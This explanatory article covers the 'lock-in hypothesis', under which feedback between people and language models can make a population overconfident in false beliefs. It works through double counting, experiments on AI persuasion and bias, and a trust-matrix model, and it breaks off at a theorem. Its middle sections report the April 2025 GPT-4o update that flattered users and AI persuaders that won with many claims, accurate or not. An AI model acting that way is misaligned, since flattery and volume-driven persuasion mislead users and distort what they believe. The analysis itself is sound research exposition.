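# How repeated exchange between people and language models can narrow beliefs and entrench false ones

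## What the hypothesis claims and the ideas it uses

According to the lock-in hypothesis, when a large group of people learns from a language model that is also learning from them, the exchange can lead the whole group to agree on a false belief and become too confident in it to change their minds.

A small case shows how this could start. A gardener sows one tray of an unfamiliar bean, and the seedlings come up after ten days. She mentions to a chatbot that this variety seems to take about ten days to sprout. The company that runs the chatbot adds conversations like hers to the data on which it trains the next version. The following spring she asks the new version how long the bean takes, and the answer is about ten days. She now thinks she has two grounds for the figure, her own tray and the opinion of a machine trained on more gardening books than she could ever read. In fact she still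 has one tray. (One remark among millions of conversations would hardly show in a real model's answers. The case becomes realistic when many gardeners share the hunch.)

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which people and models quote and summarise a single observation until it comes back as several reports, which look like independent corroboration. Treating a report that repeats known evidence as if it were new, independent evidence is called double counting. Engineers who combine readings from several sensors have had to guard against it since long before chatbots, and some researchers on social learning call it "data incest".

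### Three claims in one hypothesis

Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He, Tejasveer Chugh and Max Kleiman-Weiner put forward the version about language models in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* in June 2025. They presented the paper on 17 July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver, after bringing an earlier version to a workshop at another machine-learning conference that year. In the abstract of the earlier version, they write that a loss of diversity they had seen in ChatGPT usage data prompted the work. Because the observation came before the theory, data of that kind are a weaker test of the theory than they would be if the prediction had come first.

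The hypothesis also builds on ideas from outside machine learning. One is iterated learning, the study of what happens when each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. Another is the information cascade, in which people copy what others do instead of using what they know themselves, and a crowd ends up confident or wrong on very little evidence. Qiu and colleagues added a feedback loop in which a language model learns from people's beliefs, changes those beliefs through its output, and then learns from the changed beliefs.

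The hypothesis is that the feedback loop between people and language models "will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs", which will then be hard to dislodge with opposing evidence. The claim in the abstract is weaker, that the loop "potentially" locks in false beliefs. In the formal model, the stronger version follows only when trust between the language model and its users passes a threshold.

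The statement bundles together three claims:

- Convergence: people's beliefs become more alike.
- Overconfidence: people become surer than their evidence warrants.
- Falsehood: the belief they come to share is wrong.

Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose the bean takes thirteen days on average. Gardeners who pool results from a thousand trays will converge on thirteen and be justifiably confident, which is ordinary learning. Gardeners who settle on thirteen after five trays, then repeat the figure to one another until nobody doubts it, are overconfident but happen to be right. The harm appears only later, for example when the seed company changes the strain and they dismiss the results from new trays. A group can also be wrong without converging, if each member believes a different mistaken figure.

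Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" in three senses, and evidence for one may not support the others. In their introduction, it means that a set of ideas becomes dominant and lasting while the alternatives fade, which is mostly about convergence. In the formal part, it means the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and in the conclusion, the entrenchment of confident false beliefs. Their study of chat logs measures the variety of concepts in users' messages, so on its own it provides evidence about convergence but doesn't show how confident users are or whether their beliefs are true. The most useful working definition of lock-in is a state in which a population holds a belief so confidently that new evidence no longer changes it.

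Qiu and colleagues want the hypothesis to cover moral beliefs as well as factual ones. Their moral example is slavery, and their factual example is geocentrism, the belief that the sun goes round the earth. Where they assume no objective truth, they replace "false" with "harmful". The mathematics is harder to apply to moral beliefs because it describes people estimating a number that has a correct value.

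Other writers use "lock-in" in senses that don't require anyone to hold a false belief. *What is lock in*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, connects the term with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, use "AI lock-in" to mean depending on AI systems so heavily that people lose the skills to manage without them.

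### Precision, and what a repeated report adds

The formal model treats people as Bayesian, meaning they hold beliefs to varying degrees and revise them by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. A normal distribution, or bell curve, usually represents a belief about a quantity such as sprouting time. The curve's centre is the best estimate, and its width shows how uncertain the person is. The standard deviation and its square, the variance, both measure that width.

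Precision is one divided by the variance, so a narrow curve has high precision. The quantity is handy because it makes the updating rule very short. If a person starts with estimate *m* and precision *p*, and then sees a measurement *x* whose own precision is *s*, the course reading MIT's *Conjugate priors* (2014) gives a rule that comes to this:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + s, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,m + s\,x}{p + s}$$

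Precisions add, and the new estimate is an average in which each number counts in proportion to its precision.

Precisions can be added only if the errors are independent. One tray stood on a cold windowsill and came up late, while another stood over a radiator and came up early, so their errors partly cancel in the average. The average of two equally noisy independent measurements has half the variance of either one, and therefore twice the precision. A report that repeats the first tray's result also repeats its error, so averaging the two cancels nothing.

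Suppose single trays scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of two days. The variance is then 4, and the precision of one tray is 0.25. The gardener knew nothing about the bean before she sowed it, so after one tray her belief is ten days, give or take two.

| What the gardener has | Estimate (days) | Precision | Standard deviation (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tray, at 10 days | 10 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
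| Two trays, at 10 and 14 days | 12 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| One tray and the chatbot's echo of it, counted correctly | 10 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| One tray and the echo, counted as a second tray | 10 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| One tray and fifteen echoes, each counted as a tray | 10 | 4.00 | 0.5 |

The true answer in this example is thirteen days. After one tray, a 95% interval for the gardener's belief runs from about six days to about fourteen, which includes the true answer. After fifteen echoes, the interval runs from nine to eleven days and no longer includes it. Her estimate was no worse than estimates from a single tray often are, and it hasn't changed, but she has lost the doubt that would have let her correct it.

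Suppose she now sows a second tray, and it takes fourteen days. With her original belief, she would have raised her estimate to twelve days, but with the inflated belief she raises it only to about 10.2, a shift of less than six hours. This is a small-scale example of lock-in, although she can still recover. If the echoes stop, sixteen more trays will carry as much weight as everything she believed before. Lock-in lasts only if the circulating confidence keeps growing faster than the new evidence.

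The rule makes the problem worse because the measured value *x* appears in the formula for the estimate but not in the formula for the precision. The variance always decreases as data come in (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2022), whether the data agree or clash. A tray at fourteen days increases the gardener's certainty exactly as much as another tray at ten would have. A real person might respond to a surprising result by doubting the earlier one, but the rule doesn't allow for that because it treats the noise in each measurement as known in advance.

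Many repeated reports are only partly copies. The chatbot's answer might mix the gardener's hunch with figures from seed catalogues, and then it does add something. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. For normal errors of equal size, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, state the equivalent number as

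$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,c}$$

where *k* is the number of reports and *c* the correlation between the errors of any two of them. With *c* at zero, ten reports are worth ten. With *c* at one, they are worth one. At a correlation of one half they are worth 1.8, and however many more arrive, the total never reaches two.

Shao and colleagues also worked out a yes-or-no version, in which each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies. Someone who discards every repeat therefore also makes a mistake, by giving the reports too little weight, unless they are exact copies. To weight the repeats correctly, a person needs to know each report's provenance, meaning which original observation it came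 from, and the sentence "this bean takes about ten days" doesn't include that information.

The same gap in information causes double counting in the formal model. Qiu and colleagues give every participant two beliefs. The private belief is what someone would conclude from their own measurements alone (here, the gardener's trays). The aggregate belief also includes what others report (here, the chatbot's answer). Others can see only the aggregate belief. When the gardener next writes to the chatbot, she passes on an aggregate belief that already includes its earlier answer, and the developer trains the model on that belief as though it were new evidence. The gardener also assumes that the model has not been learning from her.

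### One person's uncertainty and the spread across many

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and two different distributions matter to the hypothesis. Posterior entropy measures one person's remaining uncertainty after updating. For a normally distributed belief with precision *p*, it equals ½ ln(2πe/*p*), so it falls whenever precision rises. Belief diversity is the spread of opinions across a population, regardless of how sure each member feels. Qiu and colleagues use "entropy" for both. They plot posterior entropy for the formal model, and in their simulations with language-model agents they report the entropy of the group's positions on an opinion scale.

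Each person's certainty and the spread of beliefs across people can change separately. For example, a hundred gardeners might each have one tray, and their estimates might scatter around thirteen days with a standard deviation of two. Each gardener's chatbot only repeats that gardener's own estimate, fifteen times. Every gardener's standard deviation drops from two days to half a day, and every posterior entropy falls by about 1.4 on the natural-log scale. The gardeners are all much more certain, but they disagree as much as before, because the spread across the hundred is still two days.

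*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) derives a result of this kind for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate what the user has said. If the chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis and the user treats them as a fair sample of the world, each user grows more certain while the population gets no closer to the truth. The users in this analysis reason correctly from what they think they are seeing, so the result doesn't depend on their wanting to be proved right.

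Belief diversity can also fall while posterior entropy stays the same. Suppose a gardening newsletter prints the average of the hundred trays, which is very nearly thirteen days. Every reader adopts the figure but still thinks "give or take two". Diversity has fallen to zero, entropy has not changed, and nearly everyone is closer to the truth than before. A fall in diversity alone is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, since successful learning also produces one.

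### How the loop differs from echo chambers and model collapse

This feedback loop differs from two better-known ones. The first involves recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a streaming site. These give each viewer more of what that viewer already liked, and the usual fear is that groups of viewers drift apart, though Qiu and colleagues report that systematic reviews have not settled whether this happens. Developers have mostly trained language models on the pooled preferences of all their users, so the expected drift is towards one shared position. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising the chatbot would not remove the problem, because it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, much like the hundred certain gardeners. The second loop is model collapse, the decline in a model's performance when developers train it on text that models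 have written. It damages the model's output and can happen without anyone believing anything. The lock-in loop damages people's beliefs, and the claim passes through people, who may add evidence of their own or only confidence. Filtering every machine-written sentence out of the training data would help with model collapse, but it would not remove the gardener's ten days, because she typed them herself.

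## How a belief passes from users to a model and back

The gardener's remark about ten days can come back to her as confirmation only if it changes the model, the model's answers change what people believe, and those people mistake the answers for fresh evidence. Their beliefs then have to reach the model again. Researchers have measured something at most of these steps, but usually one step at a time and in units that can't be converted into one another.

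### From users to the model

What a user types affects a language model fastest within the same conversation, because the model generates each reply from everything that came before it. This takes seconds and doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A memory feature can extend the effect to the same user's later chats by carrying notes forward. In both cases, the model only repeats the gardener's own figure of ten days back to her. Other gardeners will get that figure from the model only if the company trains it on text that contains the figure.

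Developers first pre-train a chat model on a huge body of text, then post-train it to shape how it answers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of data: information that is public on the internet, information from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI also increasingly uses synthetic data, which it generates with its own models.

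Posts on public forums count as internet text, so a belief can get into training even if nobody shares a chat, for example when the gardener posts the chatbot's answer on an allotment forum. OpenAI takes steps to remove duplicate content from its training data, which should catch posts copied word for word. But if a thousand gardeners each give the ten-day figure in their own words, a filter for duplicates might not reveal that all their posts trace back to one tray.

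Chats are a more direct route. OpenAI trains on people's conversations with ChatGPT unless they opt out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans (*What if I want to keep my history on*) and off by default for business customers. If someone who has opted out presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may still train on that entire conversation.

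Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, describes a similar arrangement in *Is my data used for model training?*. It uses consumers' chats for training if they allow it, and it may train on conversations that they rate. In a 2025 pop-up window, it asked existing users to choose by 8 October (Anthropic, 2025). Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, read the new terms as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since the company may use the chats of anyone who leaves the setting on. In the August 2026 privacy notice for its Gemini apps, Google lists improving its services, including its generative models, among its uses of chat data. Users can turn this off, but in the May version Google warned that it would still anonymise data from their chats to improve its services.

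OpenAI and Anthropic don't say in these statements how long a chat takes to affect a released model, but the pace of releases gives a rough idea. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year after launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At that pace of about one update every ten weeks, a widely shared opinion could in principle come back to users within months. It could also come back much later, after the people who held it have changed their minds, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years.

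These documents show only what the companies may do with chats, not how much of the training data comes from chats or how far an opinion that many users share moves the model's answers. In the formal model, a single number, λ1, represents the model's trust in each user, and the data-use statements give no way to estimate it.

There is better evidence that user feedback can change a model's behaviour. During part of post-training, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses with reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that highly rated responses become more likely. The signals cover whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

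OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In an early assessment, it said that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It thought that changes to memory and the use of fresher data might also have contributed. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

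Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users as a check on the model, and they seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trial and released the update, which it soon withdrew.

The episode shows that many small judgements by users can help change how a model treats everyone. The change was in the model's manner, though, and OpenAI didn't report that any particular belief had spread from users into the model's answers. A thumbs-up also carries much less information than users pass on in the formal model, since it includes neither an estimate nor a precision, and people may give one because an answer was quick or kind. If they give it mainly when an answer agrees with them, training will push the model towards agreeing with each user, whatever that user thinks, as in the example of the hundred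 certain gardeners.

### From the model to users

Evidence that chatbots can change people's minds is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

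In the first two experiments, AI systems moved people's ratings by about 14 points on average compared with the control group. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers, in a later experiment, by 6.9. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. After two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

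The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade participants. Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Readers would therefore put up little resistance to a false belief that a model had picked up.

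Other experiments also suggest that AI persuades people mainly through the information it presents. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Results conflict on how much it helps to tailor a message to its reader. Matz and colleagues found that tailoring made messages significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small effect in experiments published in 2025. If tailoring adds little, a chatbot can persuade a whole population with the same arguments, which would make people's beliefs more alike.

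Chatbots can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. In 2024, Costello and colleagues used dialogues with a chatbot to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this kind of result alongside one in which AI persuaded people to adopt such theories. The successful corrections suggest that confident false beliefs are not generally immune to evidence. But correction requires the chatbot to offer something more accurate than what the user already believes, and the lock-in hypothesis concerns the case where the chatbot has learned the same mistake.

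Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. One old chat would leave little for the next version of a model to learn. But someone who asks the chatbot about the same subject every week might renew the effect before it fades, so how often people use it could matter more than how persuasive any one answer is.

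The conversations also affected behaviour, at least briefly. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

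These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to the loop, for two reasons. First, the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, whereas a chatbot answering a question about beans has no such instruction and may affect people quite differently. Second, a rating from 0 to 100 mixes what someone thinks with how strongly they think it, so it can show that an opinion has moved but not whether the person is more confident than their evidence justifies.

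### Mistaking the answer for fresh evidence

People could learn a lot from a chatbot without double counting if they allowed for where its answers came from. Qiu and colleagues assume that they don't, citing work suggesting that users see language models as objective third parties. That work is evidence about people's general attitude to these systems, but it doesn't measure how much a user discounts an answer on learning that the model got it from people like them, which is what the hypothesis depends on.

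A gardener can ignore her own contribution with almost no harm, because it is so small. She makes a bigger mistake if she treats the other gardeners' reports as independent when most of them got their figure from an earlier version of the chatbot. Those reports would largely repeat that version's answer, so she would need to give less weight to all of them.

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to make this kind of discount. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked people to estimate a number from several reports that partly shared a source, and many participants counted the shared part more than once. This result makes the assumption about users plausible, but it comes from a laboratory task without a chatbot, so it doesn't show how large the error would be for someone who consults an AI system and partly knows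 how companies train it.

The weight people give a machine's answer also varies. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that agreeable chatbots increase users' trust. If so, the two directions of influence are connected, because feedback that makes a model more agreeable could also make people rely on it more. The formal model represents users' trust in the AI with a separate number, λ2. In the model's basic version, λ2 doesn't depend on what the AI has learned from users.

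### A bias that grew on the way through a network

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot combined several of these steps in one series of experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They first showed 50 people arrays of twelve faces, each array for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Most of this small bias came from the first block of trials, and it shrank with practice.

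The researchers then trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers and tested it on new arrays. It classified 65% of them as more sad, a bias of fifteen percentage points, compared with three in the training data.

The bias increased because people's answers were noisy. They had classified only 63% of the arrays correctly, so the faces did not reliably predict a person's answer. When answers are this noisy, a network can improve its predictions by giving the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on other sets of labels. When they used accurate labels but switched 3% of them to "more sad", the network's bias stayed at three points. When they used random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every array as more sad.

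A model can also exaggerate a majority view among its users. This mechanism is different from double counting, and it can distort beliefs in one pass. Suppose 53 of every 100 gardeners say the bean takes ten days, the other 47 say thirteen, and nothing else in the data helps decide between them. A model that always gives the likeliest answer would tell everyone ten. Language models choose their words with some randomness, so they may exaggerate the majority less than that, but a slight lean among users could still become a much stronger one in the model's answers.

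Next, Glickman and Sharot paired another 50 people with the network. On each of 300 trials, participants judged an array, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9% of the arrays "more sad", so they began with essentially no bias. By the last of the six blocks, they were calling 61.4% of the arrays "more sad". That figure counts only the answers they gave before seeing the network's response to the same array, so they had learned the bias and weren't simply copying.

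The researchers repeated the experiment with humans in place of the network to see whether other people would have the same influence. Fifty people studied answers from the first group and then judged new arrays on their own. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the first group's rate. In two further versions, each with 50 new participants in the final stage, the researchers misled participants about whether they were working with a person or an AI.

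| Actual source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" answers, first block to last | Changed their answer when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | A person | No significant change | 11.3% |

The last column directly measures advice-taking. People changed their minds almost three times as often when they thought a human's answers came from an AI, although the answers were of exactly the same quality. Both the label and the actual source contributed to the slower drift in people's own judgements. The network's answers were more biased, and Glickman and Sharot suggest that people also learn more easily from an AI because its judgements are less noisy.

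Participants knew only that the AI "was trained to perform the task". They didn't know that it had learned from people who were often wrong, so deferring to it was reasonable, as Glickman and Sharot acknowledge. They also didn't double count their own beliefs, because the network had never seen their answers and was in that respect an independent source.

A second task showed that the same process can improve people's judgement when the algorithm is accurate. In the task, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots travelling from left to right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and a biased one whose answers were about 25 points too high. With the biased algorithm, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 at the start. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. In a follow-up with 50 people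 who worked only with the biased algorithm, the bias averaged about five points and grew from one block of trials to the next.

People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had changed their judgements by the same amount. This is worrying if the hypothesis is right, because people can't correct for an influence they don't notice.

The third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. They then asked participants which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after showing them some of these images for 1.5 seconds each. Participants chose White men 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% of the time after. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant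 change. The question has no definite right answer, so this experiment is better evidence that people absorb a model's slant than that they adopt false beliefs.

Glickman and Sharot call what they found a feedback loop, but in the faces experiment influence ran only from the first group of people to the network and from the network to the second group. The researchers didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers. In the other two experiments, participants' answers didn't reach a model, because the dot algorithms followed fixed rules and Stable Diffusion was already on the market. Another round of training might have increased the bias further, or people's practice at the task might have reduced it. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the bias lasts once people stop working with the AI.

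### Two-way influence inside one conversation

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people and a chatbot shifted each other's opinions. The researchers recruited 266 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should make community service compulsory. Some participants read a statement that opposed their view and could search the web. The rest argued for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to take the other side. For about half of this second group, GPT-4o also had personal details and opinions that the participant had supplied.

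On a five-point scale, people who read the statement changed their rating by 0.75 points on average. Those who argued with the standard chatbot changed by 0.87, and those with the personalised one by 0.93. Neither figure was significantly different from the figure for the statement. GPT-4o moved more, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one. The average gap between person and chatbot shrank from about 3.5 points to about 1.7. (Jiang and colleagues give 259 as the number of people in the analysis, but their three groups add up to 249.)

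The small changes that Jiang and colleagues found are not directly comparable with the large effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because the studies made different comparisons. Jiang and colleagues tested what conversation adds to reading an opposing statement, which is itself a form of persuasion, while the control group in the other study talked about something unrelated. Jiang and colleagues also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so someone who was simply inconsistent between the two ratings would count as having moved. With only about 80 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect.

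GPT-4o's shift also needs careful interpretation because the model started from a position the researchers had assigned. Part of the shift may only show how easily a persistent user can override an instruction. Logical arguments, emotional appeals and personal stories each shifted its stance about 40% of the time. If that is typical, one person's anecdote can move a chatbot about as readily as a logical argument, which is roughly what happens when the gardener reports her single tray.

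Participants underestimated how far the chatbot had shifted towards their position. If a chatbot starts out disagreeing with someone and ends up mostly agreeing, a person who doesn't realise how much it shifted could easily take the final agreement as evidence for their own view. A single conversation can therefore create the conditions for double counting without any training.

The experiment covers both directions of influence, but only within one person's chat. GPT-4o's weights stayed the same, so the chatbot had no record of the previous argument when the next participant discussed the same topic. A belief could spread from the chat to other people only if the developer later trained on the transcript, which Jiang and colleagues didn't attempt.

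The GPT-4o update is the closest case here to retraining a model on feedback from people it had already influenced. It used ratings from ChatGPT users, many of whom had presumably been talking to earlier versions for months. But OpenAI described what those users liked without measuring their beliefs, so nobody can tell whether any belief passed from users to the model and back.

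## The trust-matrix model and its threshold

The experiments follow a belief through only part of the loop. Qiu and colleagues used a formal mathematical model to follow it through the whole loop, any number of times. In the model, a group of agents repeatedly measure one fixed number and tell one another what they currently think it is. The model leaves out language, topics and persuasion.

### One round of measuring and listening

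A group of *N* agents wants to know a number μ, which is thirteen days in the gardening example. In each round, every agent takes one new measurement, which equals μ plus a normally distributed random error with variance σ². The errors are independent, so every round adds new evidence, and an agent who ignored everyone else would eventually get as close to μ as she wanted.

The agent forms her private belief by averaging her own measurements. After *t* rounds, this belief has mean μ̂ and precision *p* = *t*/σ².

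Then she listens to the others. She takes the precision that each of them states, multiplies it by a trust value, and adds the results to her own private precision. If *w<sub>ij</sub>* is agent *i*'s trust in agent *j*, the precision *q* of her aggregate belief is

$$q_{i,t+1} = p_{i,t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{j,t}$$

The mean of her aggregate belief, written ν̂, is an average in which each belief counts in proportion to the precision she has given it:

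$$\hat\nu_{i,t+1} = \frac{p_{i,t+1}\,\hat\mu_{i,t+1} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,q_{j,t}\,\hat\nu_{j,t}}{q_{i,t+1}}$$

This is the ordinary rule for combining independent measurements, except that other agents' beliefs now stand where measurements should be. The trust values fill a table with *N* rows and *N* columns, the trust matrix **W**. With everyone's precisions stacked in a column, the equation for precision becomes

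$$\mathbf{q}_{t+1} = \mathbf{p}_{t+1} + \mathbf{W}\,\mathbf{q}_t$$

The matching equation for the means, where ⊙ stands for multiplying two columns entry by entry, is

$$\hat{\boldsymbol\nu}_{t+1}\odot\mathbf{q}_{t+1} = \hat{\boldsymbol\mu}_{t+1}\odot\mathbf{p}_{t+1} + \mathbf{W}(\hat{\boldsymbol\nu}_t\odot\mathbf{q}_t)$$

A trust of 0 means that agent *i* cannot see *j*'s belief or ignores it. Between 0 and 1, she suspects that *j*'s measurements are noisier than *j* claims. At 0.5, for example, she counts a belief that *j* says is worth ten trays as worth five. At 1, she takes *j*'s stated precision at face value. Above 1, she treats *j*'s belief as more trustworthy than her own.

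A trust of 1 is exactly right for a neighbour who has never listened to anybody. The agents are more careful than the gardener who counted fifteen repetitions as fifteen trays. In each round they discard their old aggregate belief and build a new one from their own measurements and the latest reports, so a report repeated twenty times does not count twenty times. They go wrong only because the reports contain evidence the agents already have.

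### Two gardeners by hand

Suppose the gardener has a neighbour who grows the same bean. Each sows one tray a season and then hears what the other believed at the end of the previous season. Let σ equal 1, so one tray adds one unit of precision, and a precision of 6 means being as sure as six trays would make someone. Each has a trust of 1 in the other.

After the first season, each has one tray and claims a precision of 1. In the second, the gardener has two trays and hears about her neighbour's one, so she correctly claims 3. In the third, she has three trays, her neighbour reports a precision of 3, and she claims 6. But her neighbour's 3 already included the gardener's first tray, so she has counted that tray twice and knows about only five different trays. In the fourth, she adds her neighbour's 6 to her own 4 and claims 10, although she knows about only seven.

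Double counting also affects her estimate. Suppose her first tray took ten days and all the others, hers and her neighbour's, took thirteen. After three seasons, the correct average of the five trays is 12.4 days. She gets 12.0 because she counts the ten-day tray twice, as if there were six trays.

The next table repeats the calculation with a mutual trust of 0.5 and of 1.5.

| Season | Trays the pair have sown | Claimed precision, trust 0.5 | Claimed precision, trust 1 | Claimed precision, trust 1.5 |
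|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 6 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.1 | 10 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 18 | 55 | 320 |
| 20 | 40 | 38 | 210 | about 19,900 |

At a trust of 0.5, a report loses half its weight each time one gardener passes it to the other, so the echoes die away. The number of trays claimed ends up rising by two a season, which matches what the pair sow. This is still slightly too confident, because the gardener gives her neighbour's trays half the weight of her own, and an uneven average is less accurate than an even one. Her estimate gains only about 1.8 trays' worth of accuracy a season.

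At a trust of 1.5, every report gains weight each time someone passes it on, and the claims soon grow by about half each season. If the first tray was again the only odd one, then after twenty seasons the gardener believes 12.6 days and her neighbour 12.4. From then on they swap figures every season, because each now does little more than repeat what the other said last. If single trays scatter by two days, the gardener would give her figure a standard deviation of about twenty minutes.

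By the twentieth season, she has twenty trays of her own, nineteen of which took thirteen days. Her trays account for 53% of her belief at a trust of 0.5, about 10% at a trust of 1, and 0.1% at a trust of 1.5.

### One language model and many users

To apply the model to chatbots, Qiu and colleagues make agent 1 a language model and the other *N* − 1 agents its users. The users don't talk to one another. The language model multiplies each user's stated precision by λ1, which stands for how strongly developers train it on what users think, and each user multiplies the language model's precision by λ2. With three users, for example, the trust matrix is

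$$\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each additional user adds another λ1 to the top row and another λ2 to the first column, and every other entry is zero.

Neither side allows for what it has already told the other. (The equations also give the language model one measurement of its own in each round, just like a user.)

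Whether confidence builds up or dies away depends on the spectral radius of this matrix, ρ, which is the factor by which circulating precision grows in each round. It can be worked out by looking for a pattern of precisions that keeps its shape as it circulates. Suppose the language model has precision *a* and every user has precision *b*. If nobody takes new measurements and everyone only passes on what they have heard, then one round later the language model has (*N* − 1)λ1*b* and each user has λ2*a*. For the pattern to keep its shape, both must have changed by the same factor η:

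$$\eta a = (N-1)\lambda_1 b, \qquad \eta b = \lambda_2 a$$

Multiplying the two equations together and cancelling *ab* leaves η² = (*N* − 1)λ1λ2. All the other eigenvalues are zero, so

$$\rho(\mathbf{W}) = \sqrt{(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2}$$

The quantity under the root is the loop strength, κ. It measures growth over a full round trip from the language model to the users and back, which takes two rounds. The number of users matters because the language model sends out one answer and receives *N* − 1 beliefs that each contain it. Since κ is a product, it is zero if either trust is zero, so a language model that never learned from its users would create no feedback of this kind, however much they trusted it.

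Qiu and colleagues call κ > 1 a relatively weak condition. With one language model and a hundred users (*N* = 101), it holds whenever both trusts are above 0.1. The loop would still amplify itself even if each side discounted the other's stated precision almost tenfold.

Even above the threshold, the effects can take many rounds to become large. If both trusts are 0.11, circulating precision grows by 10% a round, and the 47th round is the first in which a user claims more precision than everyone's measurements combined could justify. If both are 0.2, that happens in the tenth round.

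Larger populations do not automatically pass the threshold either. In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues point out that people reduce their trust as a group grows, so a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If developers weighted each user's belief in inverse proportion to the number of users, κ would hardly depend on *N*.

### The theorem and why it holds

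Qiu and colleagues' main theorem covers any trust matrix without negative entries, whoever the agents are:

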